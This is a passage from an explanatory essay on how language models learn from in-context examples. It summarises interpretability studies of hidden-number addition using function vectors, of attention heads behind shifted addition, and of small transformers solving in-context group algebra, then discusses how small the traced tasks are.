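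### Adding a hidden number

Arithmetic offers a cleaner test of whether a model takes something new from its examples. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B five examples of adding the same hidden number. After pairs such as 12 → 17 and 40 → 45, the correct answer to 31 is 36. The hidden number ranged from 1 to 30, and the model was right 87% of the time. The new input gives no clue to the hidden number, whereas a film review already suggests that the task is about sentiment.

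The researchers used a function vector, which is the output of selected attention heads averaged over many prompts for one task. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples can make the model act as if it had seen some. A vector built from only three of the model's 1,024 heads produced the right answer 79% of the time. When the researchers replaced those three heads' outputs with averages in ordinary prompts, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Replacing the outputs of three other important heads, chosen at random, almost never lowered accuracy by more than a point.

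Each of the three heads represents the hidden number in six dimensions, four for its last digit and two for its size, rather than storing thirty separate tasks. An earlier search used 25 of the hidden numbers to select a larger set of heads, and those heads worked about as well on the other five.

The model also combines information from its examples. Hu and colleagues found that if one example gives a misleading signal, later ones often shift the model in the opposite direction. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that a function vector is roughly the sum of small signals from each example, and that models give more weight to examples that make the task clear. This weighting may partly explain why identifying examples worked better than ambiguous ones in the tests on sports and people.

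But the model could already add, and the examples only supplied the number to add. The model may well be reusing the mechanism it normally uses for addition. The heads represent the number's last digit with repeating patterns, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that GPT-J uses a helix, which also repeats, for ordinary sums.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition in which every answer is one too high. In Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion weights, the researchers traced the change to a small group of attention heads. These heads may send a signal that causes later layers to add 1. If so, the model combines ordinary addition with a small correction from the examples, which is more than recognising a single stored task. The study left most of those later layers for future work.

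### Algebra with unknown symbols

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on prompts containing facts such as ab = c, where the letters stand for members of a group. A group is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules, like the hours on a clock with addition. The model has to complete a new fact, and it can't rely on what it knows about numbers because the letters change meaning from prompt to prompt.

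Suppose the group has three members and the prompt says that aa = b and ab = c. Then ac must be a, because combining a with different letters always gives different results, and a is the only letter left.

The main model had four layers and became almost perfect, even on groups of eight members that were not in its training. But it didn't work out the structure of the group by one general method. It used several simpler ones:

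- **Copying.** If the same fact appears earlier, the model repeats its answer. If only ba appears, it uses that answer for ab.
- **Finding the neutral member.** If dc = c, then d changes nothing, so dp must be p.
- **Elimination.** The model keeps track of which letters belong to the group and rules out those that can't be the answer.

One attention head did most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues planted a second copy of a fact with a wrong answer, the head supported both answers. It also copied from ba when the order of the letters mattered, which made the answer wrong. They also found a direction in the model's internal state that separated facts containing a neutral member from the rest. Steering the model in that direction made it favour the two letters in the question as answers, as if one of them were neutral.

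The model was much weaker at chaining facts together. When it could reach the answer by combining three earlier facts, it was right only about 60% of the time. It learned this method last in training. A person who understood groups would know that the combined facts must give the right answer, but the model often answered without combining them.

The model solved problems it couldn't have copied, in groups it had never seen, so this isn't mimicry. Its methods follow from properties of groups and don't depend on particular letters, but they don't form a single procedure that covers every case.

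### The size of the traced tasks

Models probably use no single algorithm to learn from a prompt. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reviews related work suggesting that the mechanism changes with the network's depth and the amount of noise in the inputs. Gibson and colleagues' model changed its method during training, and Todd and colleagues' model used several methods at once. A finding about one task may therefore not apply to another.

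The traced tasks are also tiny. Gao and Gao studied choosing between two labels, Hu and colleagues studied adding one number up to 30, and Todd and colleagues trained models on groups with at most ten members. The language models in the first two studies had no more than 8 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3 had in 2020. They answered without writing any steps, and none of the examples showed steps.

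This leaves out the most important case for algorithms, in which a model follows a worked example line by line. Such a model may not need to contain the whole algorithm, because the text it writes can hold the intermediate results. Copying heads and ordinary single-digit addition might be enough to follow Zhou and colleagues' addition prompt, which would fit with Codex's copying errors. If so, the procedure runs partly in the text, and studying how the model computes a single token would reveal only parts of the algorithm.
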